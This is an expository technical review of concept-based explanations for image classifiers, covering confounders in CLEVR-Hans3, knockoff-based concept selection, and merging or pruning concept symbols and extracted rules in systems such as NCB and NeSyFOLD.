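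For a classifier of the letters A to F, the model found switches for a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. Removing the bottom stroke from an E changed the answer to F, removing the middle stroke changed it to C, and adding a right stroke changed it to B. The answer E therefore depends on the presence of the bottom and middle strokes and the absence of the right stroke. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would have missed the absent stroke.

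A large effect on the label doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. In one version of the model, a single switch turned 4s, 7s and 9s into 1s. This changed the classifier's label without showing which part of the digit mattered. Tran and colleagues reduce the problem by penalizing switches that change many pixels or that both add and remove ink.

Redrawing can test whether a classifier uses gray, but it is less suited to testing a single gray symbol. If the new picture shows a gray object, the encoder will probably activate all four gray symbols again.

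### The confounder in CLEVR-Hans3

CLEVR-Hans3 has a built-in intervention on color, since the large cubes of class 1 are always gray except in the test images. A large drop in accuracy from validation to test therefore suggests that a network relies on gray.

*Neural Concept Binder* reports such a drop for a classifier trained on a version with one object per image, which reached 99.22% on the confounded validation images and 79.29% on the test images. The "red or gray" rule comes from a different classifier, which learned a class that does require gray.

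If the three classes were the same size and nearly all the errors were in class 1, the classifier recognized about 38% of the large cubes in the test set. A network that accepted only gray cubes would recognize about one in eight. So this classifier probably relied heavily, but not entirely, on gray. The drop doesn't show which gray symbols it used.

Stammer and colleagues introduced the dataset in 2021 to test explanatory interactive learning. In this approach, a person looks at a network's explanations and marks what it should or shouldn't use, and further training makes the explanations fit the feedback. The training loss becomes

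L = L_label + w Σᵢ r(Aᵢ, eᵢ),

where L_label measures errors in the labels, eᵢ is the explanation for image i, Aᵢ is the feedback and w is a weight. The function r measures how far the explanation departs from the feedback, for example as a mean squared difference.

The researchers compared two kinds of model. The first was an ordinary convolutional network whose explanations were heat maps, and the feedback marked the relevant objects. The second used an encoder, trained on the object properties recorded in CLEVR, to predict each object's properties, which it then passed to a set transformer. Its explanations were attributions to these properties, and the feedback consisted of the true class rules. The feedback was simulated in both cases.

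| Model | Validation (large cubes gray) | Test (large cubes any color) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| The same, with corrected heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Property-based model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| The same, with corrected attributions | 100% | 91.3% |

Correcting the heat maps made them focus more on the relevant objects but hardly improved test accuracy, because the cube and its color occupy the same pixels. Correcting the attributions to properties raised it by almost ten points. When the set transformer received the true properties instead of predicted ones, the correction brought test accuracy close to 100%, so the encoder probably caused most of the remaining errors.

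Stammer and colleagues also tried a single instruction for all images, that gray should never matter. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. These figures imply that average accuracy on the other two classes fell from about 96% to 83%. The instruction seems to have replaced some errors in class 1 with errors in the other classes, though the results varied considerably between runs.

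This kind of correction penalizes attributions, so lower attributions alone don't prove that it worked. Since integrated gradients gives no attribution to inactive symbols, a network could avoid the penalty on "gray" by checking that the seven other color symbols are inactive. Better accuracy on cubes of other colors is more convincing evidence.

### Setting the gray symbols to zero

*Neural Concept Binder* compares two ways to correct the classifier that fell to 79.29%. One trains it with an explanation loss, and the other sets the symbols that encode gray to zero in its input and retrains it. Both improved test accuracy, but setting the symbols to zero worked better and avoids the more demanding training with an explanation loss. The comparison covers only one model.

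Copies may be part of the reason. If the feedback penalizes three gray symbols but not a fourth, the classifier can shift weight to the fourth. Likewise, setting gray symbols to zero only works well if the researchers find nearly all of them. They may also lose other information, since setting a symbol like H5 to zero makes red objects harder to recognize too.

Setting every gray symbol to zero can still leave some information about gray. If only gray objects have an empty block C, the retrained classifier could learn that an empty block means gray. The improved test accuracy suggests that it didn't rely much on this clue. Setting all of block C to zero for every object would remove the clue, but also the information about other colors.

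Retraining also measures something different from the three tests of H5, namely how well a new classifier can learn the task without the gray symbols. To find out how the original classifier used them, one has to change the symbols and run that classifier without retraining it.

### Limiting false reports with knockoffs

Some of the concepts in an explanation may be there by chance. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical method to limit the share of such concepts. For each concept, a program creates an artificial counterpart called a knockoff, which it must do without using the class labels. Swapping any concepts with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. A knockoff therefore resembles its concept statistically but provides no additional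 information about the class.

The program then fits a linear model that predicts the class from the concepts and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. For concept j it computes

Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|,

where bⱼ is the coefficient of the concept and b̃ⱼ that of its knockoff. If the concept is irrelevant, either coefficient is equally likely to be the larger. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive values arose by chance. The program selects every concept with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t > 0 for which

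(1 + number of concepts with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of concepts with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

On average, at most a share q of the selected concepts is then irrelevant. Xu and colleagues used q = 0.1 in their tests. At that setting, the method must select either no concepts or at least ten, because the numerator is never less than 1, so it could never return a rule with only five symbols.

To check the guarantee, Xu and colleagues created artificial class labels from a known subset of concepts in photographs of faces. The method kept the share of false reports below 10%. When they instead selected every concept with a nonzero coefficient in an ordinary penalized model, the share exceeded 10% in most cases.

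The method was less selective with real labels. It selected over 80% of the concepts unless training also encouraged the model to use few of them. For colored digits, the selected concepts included color and brightness, which have nothing to do with the digit shown. This happened because a concept counts as irrelevant only if its true coefficient is exactly zero, and most learned concepts are at least slightly related to the class. In a separate check, Xu and colleagues changed one concept at a time, decoded the result and classified the new image. The selected concepts tended to be those that changed the label most often.

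Copies reduce the method's power, meaning its ability to find concepts that matter. Suppose G1 and G2 are always active on the same objects. Since swapping G1 with its knockoff must not change the joint distribution, the knockoff must also agree with G2 on every object. The knockoff is then identical to G1, and only chance decides whether G1 or its knockoff gets the larger coefficient. The method could easily miss both gray symbols even if the class depended entirely on gray. If the two symbols differ on a few objects, the knockoff can differ from G1 only slightly, so power is still low. Xu and colleagues' proof of their guarantee also excludes exact copies, because it assumes that no concept is a weighted sum of the others.

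Combining the gray symbols into one variable before creating the knockoffs would avoid this problem, for the same reason that one should switch them off together. But the method would still test whether gray helps to predict the class labels, and a particular network may not use gray even if it does. To test the network, one would have to replace the labels with the network's predictions.

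## How can redundant concepts and rules be merged or removed?

Merging gives several concept symbols a single name and keeps what they detect, while removing deletes a symbol. NCB, the system behind the "red or gray" rule, allows both without retraining its encoder.

### Merging and deleting clusters in NCB

NCB finds an object's symbols by looking up the nearest stored encodings, so a user can revise the concept set by editing the stored entries. To merge the two purple clusters, 9 and 10, a program relabels every entry in cluster 10 as 9. The encodings stay the same, but all purple objects now activate one symbol.

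The program deletes a cluster by removing its entries. NCB always assigns one symbol per block, so each object in the cluster then gets the number of the nearest remaining entry. This could fix a mixed concept if the block has better clusters nearby. Suppose block H also had separate clusters for red and gray objects. Deleting H5 would probably move its red objects to the red cluster and its gray objects to the gray one. But if the nearest remaining cluster was blue, the deletion would create a symbol for "red, gray or blue", which is worse than the original mix of red and gray.

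Deleting clusters needs special treatment in two cases. If a user deletes every cluster in a block, NCB gives all objects the same symbol there, so the block no longer carries any information. If the user keeps only one cluster, NCB puts all the others under a second symbol, because the remaining cluster would otherwise apply to every object. Users can also delete a single misplaced entry or add entries for a new concept.

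Both operations work within one block, so they can't merge the gray symbols C4 and O13. Deleting O13 would leave C4 as the symbol for gray, but gray objects would still get another symbol from block O, such as the one for a similar color.

### How GPT-4 and a decision tree chose

*Neural Concept Binder* compares revisions from two sources. The first is GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images. It received example images for each cluster, and the revision had four steps:

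1. GPT-4 lists the properties that occur in the images, such as shapes and colors.
2. It describes every example with these properties, for instance "cube, red".
3. If the examples of a cluster have no property in common, the program deletes the cluster.
4. If all the examples of two clusters have a property in common, the program merges them.

The third step would miss a mixed concept like H5 if all its examples happened to be large. The fourth step can merge clusters that should stay separate. For example, if a color block has one cluster of only red cubes and another of only gray cubes, the step can merge them because they share "cube", which loses the distinction between red and gray.

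Both steps also depend on consistent descriptions. If GPT-4 labels the color of an example correctly 95% of the time and a cluster has ten examples, all ten labels are correct only about 60% of the time. A valid cluster of gray objects could be deleted because GPT-4 labeled one of them silver.

The second source, which the paper calls simulated human feedback, was fully automated. A decision tree learned to predict the recorded properties of objects from the concept symbols, and a program deleted the symbols that were unimportant to the tree. The program never merged symbols, so its results are evidence only about deletion. It also had access to the objects' true properties, which a person would have to judge from example images.

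This method can remove copies. Once the tree has used G1 to separate gray objects from the rest, an identical symbol G2 can't separate them further and gets no importance. The score is therefore a poor measure of how useful G2 is on its own, because the tree could have used G2 instead and left G1 with no importance.

In a separate experiment on merging, a simulated user combined NCB's many clusters of object positions into "left" and "right". A classifier could then easily determine which half of the image an object was in. This worked because the simulated user had information about which clusters belonged together, and the experiment covered only one trained model.

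### CLEVR-Sudoku

To test the revisions, the researchers used the Sudoku puzzles with CLEVR objects instead of digits. Each digit stands for a combination of properties. For example, every 1 might be a yellow sphere, though no image appears twice in a puzzle. In the main version, 51 of the 81 cells contain an image and the rest are empty. The program also gets between one and ten example images per digit. It converts the examples into concept symbols, trains a decision tree to predict the digit from them, and applies the tree to the 51 images. An ordinary Sudoku algorithm then fills in the empty cells.

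A single wrong digit can make a puzzle unsolvable, so even a small error rate per image has a large effect. If the program identifies each image correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all 51 right with probability p⁵¹. That is 60% for p = 0.99, but only 7% for p = 0.95.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three NCB models.

| Objects | Examples per digit | No revision | GPT-4 | Decision tree |
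|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | 1 | 6.1 | 34.6 | 54.4 |
| | 3 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 64.0 |
| | 5 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| | 10 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 70.1 |
| Full CLEVR | 1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| | 3 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 36.2 |
| | 5 | 26.6 | 21.8 | 44.8 |
| | 10 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 49.0 |

On CLEVR-Easy, deleting symbols helped most when there was only one example per digit. The tree that identifies the digits then learns from nine objects, and almost any symbol active on only one of them looks useful, even if it encodes position. Deleting irrelevant symbols makes the tree less likely to use one. With ten examples per digit, the tree can find most of the useful symbols even if none are deleted.

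This probably also explains why GPT-4's revisions helped with few examples and hurt with many. They removed both irrelevant and useful information, and with more examples, removing the irrelevant information helped less while losing the useful information hurt more. The researchers blame GPT-4's inconsistent descriptions, which led it to remove or merge too much. GPT-4's revisions deleted only a few clusters on CLEVR-Easy, fewer than the decision tree did. They deleted many more on full CLEVR, where the damage was greater.

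The results behind all these averages differed greatly between models. With one example on CLEVR-Easy, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points after GPT-4's revisions and 37 after the tree's. With ten examples on full CLEVR, the three standard deviations were between 20 and 37 points.

The paper also gives results for the tree's revisions without models whose encoders worked poorly. On full CLEVR with ten examples, excluding them raises the average from 49.0% to 72.7%. If the researchers excluded one of the three models, the averages and standard deviations imply that the individual models solved about 92%, 53% and 2% of the puzzles. In that case, the worst model still failed on nearly all puzzles after deletion. Editing clusters cannot recover an object's properties if the encoder hasn't separated them.

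### From filters to rules

In convolutional networks, the candidates for merging or removal are filters, and a layer can have hundreds. ERIC, a 2020 system that uses filters as the symbols of a logic program, extracts its rules with an algorithm similar to a decision tree. Its rules contained 52 literals for a network that distinguishes bathrooms from bedrooms and 626 for one that classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign.

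Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, obtained shorter rules from networks of the same kind. Their system replaces everything after the last convolutional layer with a rule set. It first reduces each filter's map to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values. A filter k counts as active if this number is above

θₖ = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation,

with both taken over the training images. A program called FOLD-SE-M then selects the most informative filters and writes rules with exceptions, such as

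bathtub ∧ ¬bed ∧ ¬exception 1 → bathroom,

where another rule defines exception 1.

The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies determines the class. This saves literals because each rule is used only when no earlier rule applies, so it doesn't have to state that condition. If the list begins with "bathtub → bathroom" and continues with "bed → bedroom", the second rule means "bed and no bathtub", and a reader who looks at it alone will misunderstand it.

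The next table gives averages over seven datasets. Six contain between two and ten kinds of scene, and the seventh contains the traffic signs. The last column is for networks with additional training that concentrates each class on a few filters.

| | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different filters in the rules | 71 | 63 | 20 |
| Literals in the rules | 211 | 120 | 36 |
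| Accuracy of the rules | 72% | 75% | 78% |

NeSyFOLD's rules are much shorter than ERIC's but use nearly as many different filters. For bathrooms and bedrooms, they use more (16 compared with 11), so someone who has to work out what each filter represents would have less work with ERIC.

Padalkar and colleagues also report that NeSyFOLD has a higher average fidelity than ERIC, 78% against 70%. But they have no fidelity figures for ERIC on two of the scene datasets, where NeSyFOLD did well. On the other five datasets, NeSyFOLD averages only 73%.

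The networks themselves had an average accuracy of 90%, so replacing their last layers with rules reduced accuracy. The loss was small with two kinds of scene to classify, but with ten, accuracy fell from 70% to 42%, or to 44% with sparse training. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the loss to turning filter activations into zeros and ones, which discards more information when more filters are needed.

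Elite BackProp, a sparse training method, adds a term to the loss that strengthens the filters most likely to activate for a class and penalizes the rest. With five favored filters per class, the rules for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens shrank from 49 literals to 16, and accuracy rose from 84% to 86%. However, the additional training changes the network, so the shorter rules don't show that 33 literals in the original rules were redundant.

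Later work builds the conversion to zeros and ones into training. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss that pushes filter outputs towards two values. The paper reports rules that are on average 53% shorter than those of earlier methods, with 9% higher accuracy and a 3% accuracy gap to the original networks. Again, the shorter rules come from a network that was trained differently.

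### How a filter gets a name with an "or" in it

People named ERIC's filters by looking at the images that activated them most. NeSyFOLD does this automatically with images in which people have labeled every pixel. For each filter, it takes the images that activate the filter most, keeps only the regions where the filter is active, and computes for each label c

score(c) = pixels in the active region with label c / pixels in the active region.

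Padalkar and colleagues call this intersection over union, but the denominator contains only the active region. The measure corresponds to what La Rosa and colleagues call activation coverage, and it doesn't penalize a label for also covering pixels where the filter is inactive. Labels for large things such as walls may therefore score well for many filters.

The filter's name includes the highest-scoring label and every other label whose score is within a chosen margin of it. If "cabinets" scores 0.5, "door" 0.4 and "drawer" 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1_door1", while a margin of 0.05 gives "cabinets1". Whether the gloss contains an "or" can therefore depend on the margin, which is unrelated to the network. The number at the end distinguishes filters with the same label. If another filter also detects cabinets, its name contains "cabinets2", much like "Gray1" and "Gray2"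 in the NCB rules.

The researchers counted a name as correct if at least one of its labels was visible in the active regions of test images. Names were correct more often with a larger margin, but this is almost inevitable, since an additional label can only make the test easier to pass. The improvement for filters from networks with sparse training is more meaningful, because their names were correct more often even though they contained fewer labels.

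### Grouping similar filters

Padalkar and Gupta (2023), in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, merge filters without retraining the network. For each filter, their program finds the ten images that activate it most and compares its maps for these images with those of every other filter by cosine similarity. Filters with an average similarity above 0.8 join the first filter's group. The program then averages the activations within each group and applies a threshold to the average.

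| Dataset | Literals, single filters | Literals, groups | Accuracy, single filters | Accuracy, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 28 | 11 | 92% | 93% |
| 3 kinds of room | 49 | 31 | 84% | 86% |
| 5 kinds of room | 131 | 83 | 64% | 65% |
| 10 kinds of room | 78 | 184 | 20% | 30% |
| Handwritten digits | 271 | 216 | 91% | 90% |
| Traffic signs | 418 | 320 | 75% | 76% |

Except with ten kinds of room, grouping shortened the rules in this table by 20% to 61% and changed accuracy by at most two points. This is probably because of the averaging. If one of several bathtub filters misses a bathtub, the group average may still be above the threshold, so the rules need fewer exceptions to correct for mistakes.

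For ten kinds of room, the rules became longer with grouping. Padalkar and Gupta explain that the program found no rules in two of five runs without grouping, but in only one with it, and that these failed runs lowered the average length. This seems to explain only part of the increase. If the averages count a failed run as zero, the successful runs averaged about 130 literals without grouping and 230 with it. Their accuracy was about 33% and 38%, respectively, so the additional literals may have helped.

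The method merges filters into groups, but it doesn't reduce the number of concept symbols, because every filter gets its own group and a filter can belong to several. If two filters are similar only to each other, their groups are identical. The rules get shorter because the second group gives FOLD-SE-M no new information.

Filters with similar maps can also have different meanings, because the maps are compared only by where the filters are active. Suppose a network trained on CLEVR-Hans3 has one filter for gray and another for cubes. In the ten images that activate the gray filter most, the gray objects may well all be large cubes. Both filters would then be active in the same places, and the program would put the cube filter into the gray filter's group. This would mix the two concepts and hide the confounder that a reader of the rules should notice. Comparing the filters on images with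 cubes of other colors would prevent this.

### Merging rules that say nearly the same thing

Rules can also be redundant when every concept symbol in them is useful. On a sample of inputs, one can measure how close a rule comes to being redundant. The inclusion of rule A in rule B is

inc(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|,

the share of the inputs satisfying A that also satisfy B. Suppose 50 objects satisfy A, 80 satisfy B, and 48 satisfy both. Then inc(A, B) = 0.96 and inc(B, A) = 0.60. If both rules predict class 1, one could delete A and leave only two of its objects without a rule. The Jaccard overlap is 48/82 ≈ 0.59, which doesn't show that nearly all of A lies within B.

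If both inclusions are close to 1, the rules are nearly equivalent, and one can keep only the shorter rule. If both are close to 0 but the rules differ in just one literal, merging them may still make sense. For example, the rules large ∧ P1 → class 1 and large ∧ P2 → class 1, where P1 and P2 are two clusters of purple, can be merged into large ∧ (P1 ∨ P2) → class 1. Giving both clusters the single name "purple" shortens this to large ∧ purple → class 1.

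Deleting several nearly redundant rules in a row is riskier than deleting one. Suppose rule A covers 50 objects, 48 of which also satisfy rule B, and B covers 1,000 objects, 96% of which also satisfy rule C. A program could delete A because B covers most of its objects, and then delete B because C covers most of B's. If the 40 objects that B covers and C misses all satisfy A, C covers at most 10 of A's 50 objects. After each deletion, a program should therefore compare the remaining rules with the original rule set, not just with the previous one.

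Some classifiers add up the contributions of many rules, so deleting a duplicate changes their output. If two rules with the same condition add 2 and 1 to the score for class 1, the merged rule has to add 3. When the conditions are only approximately the same, summing the weights is not exact, so the weights need adjusting. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) does this for a model that predicts the next event in a sequence. It simplifies the conditions of the learned rules, puts the rules back into the network, and retrains only the output layer.

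The simplification shortened the conditions and reduced the number of rules active in each prediction. Accuracy rose on some datasets, which the paper attributes to more precise rules, but fell on others even though the weights could adapt.

### Removing one symbol at a time

A concept symbol is inert if removing it alone leaves every prediction unchanged. Removing all the inert symbols together can still change predictions when some of them are copies of each other. For example, each of four gray symbols can be inert even though the network needs at least one of them.

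The solution is to remove one symbol at a time and retest the others after each removal. The program removes the first three gray symbols, then keeps the fourth because it now matters. As with abductive explanations, the order of removal determines which symbol remains, so the order can be chosen to keep the symbol with the clearest gloss. For the large gray cubes, C4 ("gray") would be a better choice than H5 ("red or gray").

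Removing symbols one at a time can also leave redundant symbols in place. Suppose a network adds 2 to the score for class 1 when G1 is active and subtracts 2 when G2 is active, and the two symbols always agree. Their effects cancel, so removing both changes nothing. But removing only one changes the score of every gray object by 2 and may change its label, so neither symbol is inert. To find such cases, a program also has to test symbols in groups, and pairs with a high Jaccard overlap are the natural candidates.

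Setting an NCB symbol to zero to remove it leaves its block empty, so it may be better to give all objects the same symbol in that block and retrain the classifier.

### Concept lists written by language models

When a language model writes the concept list, duplicates often have similar names. For example, it may list "gray", "gray color" and "silver-gray" for different classes. A program can compute a text embedding for each name, then go through the list and drop any name whose similarity to one already kept is above a threshold.

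The order of the list can affect which concepts are removed. Suppose "silver" has a similarity of 0.92 to both "gray" and "white", which have a similarity of 0.85 to each other. With a threshold of 0.9, a list that begins with "silver" loses both other colors, while a list that begins with "gray" loses only "silver".

A lower similarity threshold removes more synonyms but also more distinct concepts. "Red" and "gray" are both color words and may have similar encodings, although no CLEVR object is both. "Gray" and "like an elephant's skin" may be active on the same images without sharing a word. Text similarity therefore suits a first pass, before anyone has run the concepts on images. One can then count how often the remaining concepts are active together. Concepts that have similar encodings but are rarely active on the same images should probably both stay.

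How many concept names can be dropped also depends on the task. Peirone and colleagues cut their vocabulary to a sixth of its size with little loss, but lost much more when they cut it further, presumably because the synonyms were already gone and they were now removing real distinctions.

### What pruning costs

Copies of a symbol are redundant only while they all work. Suppose three symbols for gray each miss 10% of gray objects and are wrongly active on 1% of other objects, with independent errors. The table compares ways of reducing them to one symbol.

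| Method | Gray objects missed | Other objects wrongly called gray |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy | 10% | 1% |
| Active if any copy is active | 0.1% | 3% |
| Active if at least two are active | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Active only if all three are active | 27% | 0.0001% |

When three symbols all stand for gray, taking a majority vote gives fewer false positives and false negatives than deleting two of them, because two correct symbols can outvote a wrong one. The reader still sees only one symbol for gray. This may be why grouping filters sometimes made Padalkar and Gupta's rules more accurate as well as shorter. In practice the benefit is smaller, because symbols from the same encoder tend to fail on the same objects, such as those in deep shadow, and voting doesn't help if their errors are identical.

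Taken literally, a rule with C4 ∧ O13 ∧ P6 requires all three gray symbols to be active, so it would reject more than a quarter of the gray objects here, as the last row shows. A network that adds up the evidence might still accept nearly all of them. If so, dropping two of the three literals would bring the rule closer to the network's behavior.

Pruning the explanation has different effects from pruning the network. Shortening a rule from large ∧ G1 ∧ G2 to large ∧ G1 doesn't change the network's predictions, but the rule then omits a symbol that the network may depend on. Removing G2 from the network's input and retraining it ensures that the network doesn't depend on G2, but the network can no longer use G2 as a backup for G1. Shortening the rule is suitable for describing which objects the network accepts, and retraining without G2 is suitable for building a classifier that is easier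 to check.

### How much people can follow

The usual argument for accepting these drawbacks is that people understand short explanations better. Padalkar and colleagues measure interpretability by the size of the rule set, citing a 2019 study by Lage and colleagues in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret.

This supports pruning in general, but it doesn't establish how small a rule set must be to be easy to understand. Counting literals also ignores how clear each one is. "Cabinets1_door1" and "gray" each count as one literal, although the first leaves open whether the filter detects cabinets or doors. Merging can make a rule set shorter but less clear. For example, merging a red cluster with a gray one removes a symbol from the rules but creates another ambiguous concept, "red or gray".

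The right length also depends on what a reader wants to know. For a single prediction, NeSyFOLD can print the rule that applied and show which of its conditions were met. Padalkar and colleagues argue that a large number of rules is then less of a problem, because an expert who checks one prediction doesn't have to read them all. Someone looking for confounders has to compare the rules for whole classes, and a hundred superfluous literals can make the literal for "gray" easy to miss.
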